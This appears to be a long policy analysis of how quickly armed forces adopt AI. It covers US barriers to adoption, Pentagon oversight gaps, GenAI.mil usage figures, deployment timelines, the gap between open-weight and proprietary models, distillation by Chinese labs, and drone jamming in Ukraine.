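Bad equipment is the obvious alternative explanation. British tanks were unreliable, and their standard gun had no high-explosive shell, which crews needed against anti-tank guns. But the missing shell supports Kuo's argument, since an army that expected tanks to fight mainly other tanks had little reason to supply one. The British later relearned how to combine tanks with infantry and artillery, and won at El Alamein in the autumn of 1942. They also had about twice as many tanks as their opponents there, so better methods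 don't fully explain the victory.

Scholars have mostly studied innovations that succeeded, so nobody knows how common harmful ones are. But Kuo's case shows a risk in reorganising around a sudden lead. A military that dismissed its image analysts because a model did their work faster would have nobody to fall back on if an enemy learned to fool the model or its supplier withdrew it.

### Eight barriers in the US military

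Steckler examines how these problems arise inside one organisation. He served as a US Army aviation officer, and for the Carnegie study he interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He chose autonomous drones as his case because they are among the hardest forms of military AI to adopt. He sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping classes and considers what would happen to each in a total war against an equal opponent.

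| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Cultural inertia | The army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that some units left behind when they deployed | Would persist at first, then give way |
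| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of a single drone, one for the aircraft and one for its munition | Would ease quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Would probably fall first |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that building drones in America, without Chinese parts, costs 100 times more | Output would grow, but some parts would stay scarce |
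| Testing and evaluation | The navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, needed six years of work and testing after its first flight | Would speed up, but commanders would still demand basic safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, unsure about using it in combat | Would remain difficult at scale |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Would speed up, but people would still approve the use of force |

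Steckler knows the helicopter example at first hand. From 2014 the army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, a drone that ground brigades had used mainly to gather intelligence. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. The army nevertheless named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea. In 2024 the army was still publishing papers praising the pairing, months after announcing that it would end the programme. It had resisted a new way of fighting, but it also clung to this failed change because officers had more to gain from reporting success than from admitting a problem.

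Money and senior support alone do not remove such obstacles. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Under the pressure of a war for survival, it has done so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that fails. F-16 fighters took longer to bring into use. The first arrived fifteen months after the United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have them. Ukraine then needed several more months, and lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Drone factories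 would also struggle to speed up, because emergency funding cannot quickly replace Chinese batteries, rare earths and basic chips. Steckler concludes that what a force has built and trained with before a war will matter much more than what it can improvise once the war begins.

One of Steckler's examples shows that the barriers are not always high. A small American company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to supply LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. This did not require a total war. Adoption-capacity theory explains the case quite well, because the drone was cheap and did not threaten anybody's career. Steckler's list is less useful for predicting such successes, because he does not estimate how much delay each barrier causes.

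### Too few people to check the Pentagon's AI

Some delays come from testing and oversight that protect the user. Steckler argues that the military should speed up these checks without abolishing them, but in May 2025 the Pentagon decided to cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by almost 74% and its budget by 80%.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI, is also very small. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete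 in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no formal charter.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but officials who build military AI should know who will monitor it.

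The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If oversight only causes delay, leaving seven oversight jobs unfilled should help the Pentagon adopt AI faster.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Military Times the opposite, that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be considered the same thing. The captain who put off the update already had access to the software, but nobody had given him enough reason to trust it. Skipping a test can get a system onto a ship sooner but still delay its use.

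The Pentagon has trouble even identifying the people who could help it adopt AI. In December 2023, GAO recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. In October, GAO asked Congress to order the Pentagon to act. GAO had also urged federal agencies, in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases so that offices are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

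### China's armed forces

Outsiders know much more about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys than about what its soldiers can use. CSET researchers examined 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, a commentary from an American think tank, reports that state-owned companies and defence research institutes were at the centre of this market, but many less traditional suppliers also won contracts. The notices do not show whether units have trained with the AI. The Replicator programme was not a success, but someone who saw only its contracts could easily have thought it was.

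FPRI's commentary argues that central direction helps China. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government pushes universities and private companies to work with the PLA and removes obstacles to contracts between them. The Pentagon has also adopted some central direction. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up seven leading projects and gave every service and command thirty days to name at least three more to follow them. A board that meets monthly can waive rules that are not required by law.

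Soviet history gives reasons to doubt that orders from the top are enough. The Red Army adopted deep operations on orders from above, then largely lost the doctrine in Stalin's purge. Soviet central planning also failed to produce a navy that could use aircraft carriers in combat. In China, Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers since 2023, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Officers who fear for their careers may be reluctant to report that a favoured system doesn't work. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had few chances to discover such failures in combat.

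Ding also argued in 2023, according to Lawfare's summary, that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. His argument concerns the whole economy, and the PLA could do better than the average Chinese company. It might also try harder, because Horowitz argues that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so have an incentive to hand some military decisions to algorithms.

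Central direction probably helps the PLA buy AI, obtain data and install the same system in many units. It probably helps less when success depends on junior officers experimenting and telling their superiors what went wrong. Public evidence does not yet show which effect is stronger, so Horowitz's fear that China will adopt AI faster than the United States is plausible but unproven.

### Whether software is different

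Most of this evidence comes from ships, tanks and drones. A trained AI model costs almost nothing to copy, and a user can often start by typing a question, so the history of the aircraft carrier may seem a poor guide to how organisations will absorb AI.

The objection is right about cost. Horowitz himself expects software to spread faster than hardware once someone has paid for the computing power to create it. Steckler agrees that software-only tools are easier to build, test and distribute than drones. But these tools still need data centres, which can take years to build, and their mistakes make commanders wary of relying on them for important decisions.

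But organisations may still have to reorganise to use a cheap capability. Suicide bombing needed hardly any equipment, yet established groups failed to adopt it. American businesses are a closer comparison, since they can buy the same AI models as anyone else and have no weapons to test. Census Bureau figures show that only 19.5% of them used AI in May 2026, and 36.1% of those with more than 250 employees (Fortune, 2026). Some of the others may have had no good use for it. The figures also probably understate how far AI has spread, because employees may use it without reporting it. Even so, they show that organisations can take years to adopt a technology that is already available.

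Software can also spread without an order from above. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whose book on information technology and military power is the subject of Grossman's *Book Review*, has studied FalconView, a mapping program for ordinary PCs. American military pilots helped develop it in the 1990s. It spread between squadrons because pilots found it more convenient than the official planning system, and the squadrons didn't have to reorganise to use it.

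The delay depends on how much of the surrounding work has to change. Suppose a force takes one month to install a model on secure computers and three months to train its users. If the users keep their existing jobs, fielding takes four months. If the force must also spend two years writing new doctrine and forming new units, fielding takes twenty-eight. If following up a first success takes another three months, an actor with an eight-month lead has time to exploit it in the first case but not in the second. A cyber agency whose operators already break into networks could therefore use a better model long before an air force could replace its fighter squadrons with drones.

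## How fast AI software is deployed compared with earlier weapons

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. Within two months more than a million people had used it. The British army took fourteen months to go from 32 tanks in action at Flers to 476 at Cambrai. Software spreads faster than tanks did, but a person who has logged in to a website is much less ready for war than a tank crew.

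### Four clocks

Before a force can rely on a new capability, it may have to finish four kinds of work, and each runs on its own clock:

1. Copying. Britain had to build every tank in a factory. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, although it needs chips to run each copy.
2. Access. Tanks had to cross the Channel and reach the front by rail. A model's users need an account, a suitable network and permission.
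3. Connection. A tank attack needs artillery support and some way of passing on orders. A model needs data from satellites, ships or supply depots, and a way to get its results to the people who decide.
4. Practice. Soldiers and commanders have to learn new tactics, and sometimes form new units, before they fight differently.

Digital distribution almost eliminates copying time. It can cut the time needed to get access from months to days if the network and the permission already exist. It saves less time on connection. Engineers can send the same software to every unit, but they have to write it first, and the data's owners have to agree to share the data. Digital distribution does little to shorten the time needed for practice.

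Some uses need only part of this work. A clerk drafting a memo needs a copy of the model and access to it. A targeting officer also needs the model connected to the images it searches for targets. An air force that wants to replace fighter squadrons with drones has to do all four parts.

### What the GenAI.mil figures count

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* gives the usual figures for the platform's growth, from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, but neither number is quite right.

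Both come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Michael said in June that there had been just 80,000 AI users in December. In May, the Department of War (2026) had reported him giving the same figure as the average number of AI users across the department before he took the job nearly a year earlier. Both times he was counting users of any kind of AI, not users of GenAI.mil, which had none until it opened.

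Michael also said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. But on 23 June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) counted just over 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. If both figures described GenAI.mil, more than 90% of the people who had ever used it would have been using it every day, including on weekends and leave.

The number of prompts makes this very unlikely. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May, which is about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, or 350,000 prompts a day. If each person sent only one prompt a day, about 350,000 people used the site on an average day, and if they sent more, fewer people did. Use was growing, and some people may have used other AI tools,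 but the 1.5 million were probably people who had tried the site at least once.

GenAI.mil passed a million users by 9 February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but growth then slowed, and it had only 1.7 million by the end of August. On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the site, which had previously offered only Google's Gemini. In late September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported that more people had used the site in a week than in its first nine months. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) gives a smaller figure. "Power user" has no standard definition, but this figure is probably closer than the weekly total to the number of people whose work has changed.

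### Tanks, atomic bombs and software

The table compares GenAI.mil with two earlier weapons and with Maven, the software that American staff used for targeting in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the latest count of Maven's users.

| Capability | Start | Large-scale use | Time | What the numbers count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 32, September 1916 | 476, November 1917 | 14 months | Tanks sent into one battle | Spartacus Educational; histories of Cambrai |
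| Atomic bomb | 2, 1945 | 438, 1951 | 6 years | Bombs in stock | Department of Energy |
| Maven | Project began in 2017 | Over 100,000, September 2026 | 9 years | People who use the system | Harper |
| GenAI.mil | 0, December 2025 | Over 1 million, February 2026 | 2 months | People who have used the site at least once | MeriTalk |

GenAI.mil grew fastest partly because its users had the least to learn. Michael explained that many already used such tools at home but couldn't get them at work. Tank crews in 1916 had no such practice. He also compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, which is a fairer comparison for the site than a tank.

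Maven is a better test of military software, because it handles live intelligence and its users rely on it in war. Maven took nine years to reach a tenth as many users as GenAI.mil reached in two months. Those nine years overstate how long it would take to deploy a new model now, because the project began with software for recognising objects in drone footage and engineers built most of the present system later. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older computer systems. A better model can now use Maven's existing connections, as Claude did when the Pentagon added it.

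### Why logging in is not fielding

Deploying AI software requires trained users, but in June only 50,000 people, about 3% of the 1.5 million, had signed up for training on GenAI.mil. There was a waiting list. Michael said he was talking about "the average employee", not the people fighting in the Middle East.

His examples were writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, which he said now took five hours of staff time instead of 200. If that is accurate, staff could spend the time saved on more useful military work. But *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that nobody has shown the work is any good. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members liked the site for memos and slides but doubted that it was a "military force multiplier".

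Issuing equipment faster than soldiers can learn to use it has gone badly before. Michael Hay, an army psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, cites the M16 rifle, which American troops in Vietnam received with little training and no cleaning kits. Many jammed in firefights. Hay worries more that people will trust AI too much. In NASA experiments, airline-style crews whose electronic checklists gave wrong cues followed those cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding.

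A wrong answer from a model can look just like a right one, whereas a soldier notices at once when a rifle jams. Users therefore especially need training in when to doubt a model, but a million people can get the same faulty tool through a website long before they receive any.

### The Pentagon's strategy of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to shorten most of these delays by order. In a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), he told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to measure how quickly they adopt new systems. He gave the following deadlines, among others:

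| Clock | What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Make the latest models available to the forces | 30 days after their public release |
| Connection | Give CDAO up-to-date lists of data and of the ways into each system | 30 days after the memorandum |
| Connection | Justify any refusal to give CDAO data | 7 days |
| Practice | Name someone in each service and command to develop AI and tactics together | 30 days after the memorandum |
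| Practice | Have users demonstrate the seven leading projects | 6 months after the memorandum |

The deadlines for changing practice cover appointments and demonstrations, because nobody can order a force to form new habits by a certain date. But Hegseth gave the services an incentive to form them, since exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding.

The 30-day deadline for new models is the most ambitious. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models "months or years old", and told CDAO to make fast delivery a main criterion when buying them. Results so far have depended on the supplier. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for the part of Google that sells to the government,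 but the release date is easy to check.

ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February that it was joining the platform, but staff could not use ChatGPT there until 31 August, 203 days later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon already had Google's service running, so Google only had to change the model behind it, while a new supplier had to get a whole product onto the platform. Thirty days therefore looks realistic for replacing a model, but not yet for adding a supplier.

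Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and its effect on their mission. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so popular office tools could get more funding than they deserve. FPRI suggests measures closer to fielding, such as the time until a system's first use in operations and the time needed to restore an older version when an update fails. It also warns that sharing data more widely gives foreign spies more to steal.

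### Approval, secret networks, testing and training

FPRI considers faster security approval the most important part of the strategy. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the security risk by signing an authority to operate (ATO). Stanley, who runs CDAO, says getting an ATO can take up to 18 months. (The office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).) Choosing a supplier now takes less than ten days in some cases, so buying the software may no longer be the slow part.

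Eighteen months is the worst case. GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the order to launch it, according to Marcuse, so the Pentagon can move quickly when its leaders care about a project. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's approvals instead of repeating the work. CDAO is also testing AI agents that write some of the security documents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

Secret networks add another delay. Nine months after its launch, GenAI.mil still handled only unclassified data, some of it sensitive. Michael says that secret work needs separate data centres, cut off from other networks, and the Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion in the 2027 budget for new supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Some frontier models, starting with Anthropic's, do run on secret networks, but that doesn't give three million people access to them. Marcuse wants the Pentagon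 to find secure ways to use ordinary commercial data centres instead, which would probably be faster and would also benefit Google.

Testing can take from two weeks, as with some drones in wartime Ukraine, to six years, as with the US Navy's Fire Scout helicopter. The 30-day deadline creates a new problem, because if testers need 60 days to examine a model and the Pentagon replaces it every 30, they will always be reporting on a model no longer in use. They would need automated tests that they can repeat for each version and a quick way to restore the previous one.

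The time needed for training depends on the job. Operators can learn to use the target-recognition software on Ukraine's small drones in half an hour. Specialists take far longer to find and train, and the Navy plans to take until 2029 to double its number of qualified data scientists and AI engineers.

### Mean Time to Effect

The US Navy's AI strategy, which the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced in July, describes a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle". The Navy's measure for the whole path from information to action is Mean Time to Effect, the average time from when it captures new data until it responds or adapts in some concrete way. This is mainly a measure of how fast the Navy learns, rather than of the tempo of single strikes.

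GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists the five steps. Suppose a destroyer meets a new kind of radar jamming:

1. The ship's sensors record the signal automatically, which takes almost no time.
2. The crew sends the recording ashore. The connection is poor, so this takes 6 days.
3. Security staff decide how secret the recording is and who may see it, which takes 12 days.
4. Engineers analyse it and write a software update that counters the jamming, in 4 days.
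5. The Navy tests the update and sends it to the fleet, in 8 days. Ships then record how well it works, and the cycle begins again.

The time to effect in this case is 30 days. If another problem takes 50 days, the mean for the two is 40.

MeriTalk reports that the Navy wants to use the steps to find bottlenecks. In the example, an AI that wrote the update instantly would save 4 days, while software that made the security decision in one day would save 11. With the faster security decision, the Navy could adapt about 19 times a year instead of 12 if the enemy changed its jamming after every update. The Navy plans to start putting generative AI on ships by the end of December 2026 and to have a tool for automatic security classification by the end of March 2027.

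One programme reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, according to The Decoder. That is 960 times faster, but only for a single task, and it would shorten the time to effect by less than a week.

The measure could improve even while most sensor data went to waste. If the Navy averages only the cases in which it eventually acted, a recording that never leaves the ship doesn't count. In 2025 the Navy's chief AI officer, Stuart Wagner, said that masses of sensor data were languishing on ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). The measure also doesn't show whether a quick response was a good one.

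### Is a lead of a few months militarily meaningless?

A Cipher Brief article argues that a lead of a few months over Chinese models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official quoted in the article, says most AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. He expects that once both sides have good enough models, the advantage will go to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to better data.

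The history of Maven and the long approval times support this view. A slightly better model also makes little difference for many jobs. For example, a clerk will not write a much better memo with this month's model than with last spring's.

But a force doesn't have to absorb AI all over again each time a better model comes out. Once it has built the connections and trained the users, it can replace the model everywhere at once, as Google did on 19 May. No army could have replaced all its tanks in a day. For such a replacement, what matters is

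*lead in the field = lead in models + rival's deployment time − own deployment time*

Suppose a country's AI companies are three months ahead of a rival's. If both sides' forces take one month to deploy new models, the country's forces are also three months ahead, and they stay ahead for as long as the companies do. If the country's forces take seven months, as the Pentagon did with ChatGPT, and the rival's take two, the country's forces are two months behind despite its companies' better models. A short lead can therefore matter a great deal, but only to a force that has already done the slow work needed to deploy new models quickly.

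Cyber operations are the clearest case of fast deployment. Operators need no new vehicles or factories, so a better model could change what they achieve within weeks. Models may also become much better in only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute has twice raised its estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing, according to The Decoder.

AI may also shorten the slow work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into a different programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

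AI could speed up part of the work of connecting a model to a command system, since much of that work is adapting old programs and writing documents. Suppose the job takes twelve months, with six for writing software, three for security documents, and three for testing and decisions. If AI makes writing the software and documents ten times faster, the total falls to just under four months. A force with a six-month lead could then use the model before its lead ended.

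But the rewrites were easier than most military projects. The engineers had a working program to compare with the new one, owned all the code, and didn't need an admiral's permission. AI can write the documents for a security approval in minutes, but an official still has to read them and accept the risk. The rewrites also aren't evidence of how quickly pilots or infantry can learn new tactics. The Cipher Brief is probably right about uses of AI that require new units and new ways of fighting, and wrong about cyber operations and systems like Maven that already have their data and users.

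### Access that can end overnight

A company that can update a model everywhere in a day can also switch it off just as quickly. The makers of the British tanks could not disable tanks they had already delivered. If they had fallen out with the government in 1917, the army would have run short of spare parts but would still have had its tanks in France.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Michael, a top Pentagon official, later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). The Pentagon eventually broke off the relationship itself, declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products.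 In August a federal judge called these actions "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent. Governments can also cut off a company's customers, as the US government did with Anthropic's Mythos model in June.

An enemy could also cut off access to the AI by breaking the connection. The Cipher Brief says that most military AI works only online, and that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud. The Navy's plan to run models on its ships would reduce this risk and make it harder for a supplier to switch the models off. But a ship that is out of contact can't receive new models, so it would lose some of the speed of deployment that makes software attractive.

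The Pentagon can also lose access to a model much faster than it can replace it. If adding a new supplier took as long as adding ChatGPT did, the Pentagon would wait nearly seven months, which is longer than many estimates of the American lead.

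## How rivals close the gap or act to prevent it

Rivals can end a lead by copying the capability, countering it, or attacking before the leader can use it. Copying is unusually easy in AI because a trained model is a file, and anyone who can query it can train another model on its answers.

### Ways to copy a model

Rivals can learn from a leader's release even when the leader doesn't disclose its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 and published its method for other developers to use. Raschka (2026) puts R1's lag behind o1 at 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Knowing that long reasoning worked probably saved DeepSeek many failed experiments.

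R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it. A rival that downloads such a model skips the training but still needs chips. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An intelligence agency can run a model that large, though most people who download it can't.

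Theft would do the same for a model its owner wanted to keep secret. A file as large as Kimi K3's takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would get the leader's current model, perhaps an unreleased one, but not the staff or methods needed to build the next one.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might send 100,000 mathematics problems to a rival's model, keep the correct answers, and train its own model to predict them word by word. The original 2015 technique also used the stronger model's probabilities for each possible answer. Today's version usually needs only the text, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In one Chinese university project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples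 in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

Distillation is cheap, though some figures understate its cost. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford project in which students reproduced a model's behaviour for $600. That sum covered 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model and a short final round of training, but not the cost of training the model they started with, which Meta had already paid.

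### How far behind the followers are

Raschka's estimate uses an index that puts scores from many tests on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best proprietary model had since reached 368.

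Ninety-three days is slightly too long for the window rule, because it includes the 29 days since Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. That release came 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level, so a force that had begun using Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had about two months before anyone could download an equal model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That applies to both Moonshot and Anthropic, so the true lag could be longer or shorter.

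The research group Epoch AI finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index built from hacking and security tests. In October the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

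Most other estimates are between these two. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
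| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

None of these is the gap between the United States and China. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is further behind than the best Chinese one, and companies in both countries keep some models to themselves.

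It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed there. But for general ability, the list of studies on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Elbaum relies on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. The Chinese deficit on it fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, but this may be because users find it harder to tell two very good answers apart.

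### Is distillation the main reason?

In September 2026, three American security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide the source of their requests. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. A US official made a similar claim to Reuters, whose investigation appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

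The advisory is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale but poor evidence of how much it helped. The models it lists as supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. "Billions of tokens" is also less than it sounds. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small amount of excellent data late in training can help far more than its share suggests, but the advisory doesn't estimate how much more.

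Most people who follow the Chinese companies closely give distillation a smaller role. Two people familiar with the developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation, and notes that K3 is exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 appeared in early June and K3 was out by the end of July. Seven weeks is enough to improve a nearly finished model, but probably not to train one of that size.

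The best test of whether rivals can catch up without copying a leader's model is a case where the leader withholds it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Z.ai could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview, which it could not query. But Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), and that may have helped it catch up.

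Distillation probably saves followers time and money without being the main reason they keep up. Ending it would temporarily set some of them back, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. They could also use open-weight models as teachers, which nobody can cut off. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks these may even be easier to distill from.

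American companies can still make copying slower. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities and quietly giving suspected distillers altered answers. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of important new models for a period before public release. If rivals need four months to copy a model after its release, three months of exclusive use would extend the Pentagon's lead from four months to seven. The company would lose three months of sales, and the Pentagon would gain nothing if it spent all that time approving the software.

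### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

A rival that can't copy a capability may still be able to make it useless. Since 2023, both armies in Ukraine have flown huge numbers of small attack drones by radio, with pilots steering by the picture from the drone's camera. A jammer near the target drowns out the signal, which is already weak there because the drone is far from its pilot and close to the ground. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that by early 2025, 60 to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type were failing to reach their targets. Pilot errors and faults in the cheap drones contributed to these failures, as well as jamming.

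In the spring of 2024 Russian troops began to use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The signal travels through the fibre, so a jammer cannot block it, and the drone sends out no radio signal that would reveal the pilot's position. Ukrainian units were using their own fibre-optic drones by early 2025. The spool adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, and the fibre can snag or break. Both armies hung nets over roads and gave soldiers shotguns, which work whether a drone is controlled by radio or by fibre.

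The AI guidance that Joshi described avoids jamming in another way, because the drone no longer needs its radio link on the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported similar hit rates in 2025, about 70 to 80% with the software and 10 to 20% without it, so one or two drones could hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. Smoke, decoys and nets can still defeat such a drone, so the hit rate may fall as defenders adapt.

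Each advantage in this cycle lasted for months at most, and other weapons have lost theirs even faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adjusted their jamming, the rate was 6%.

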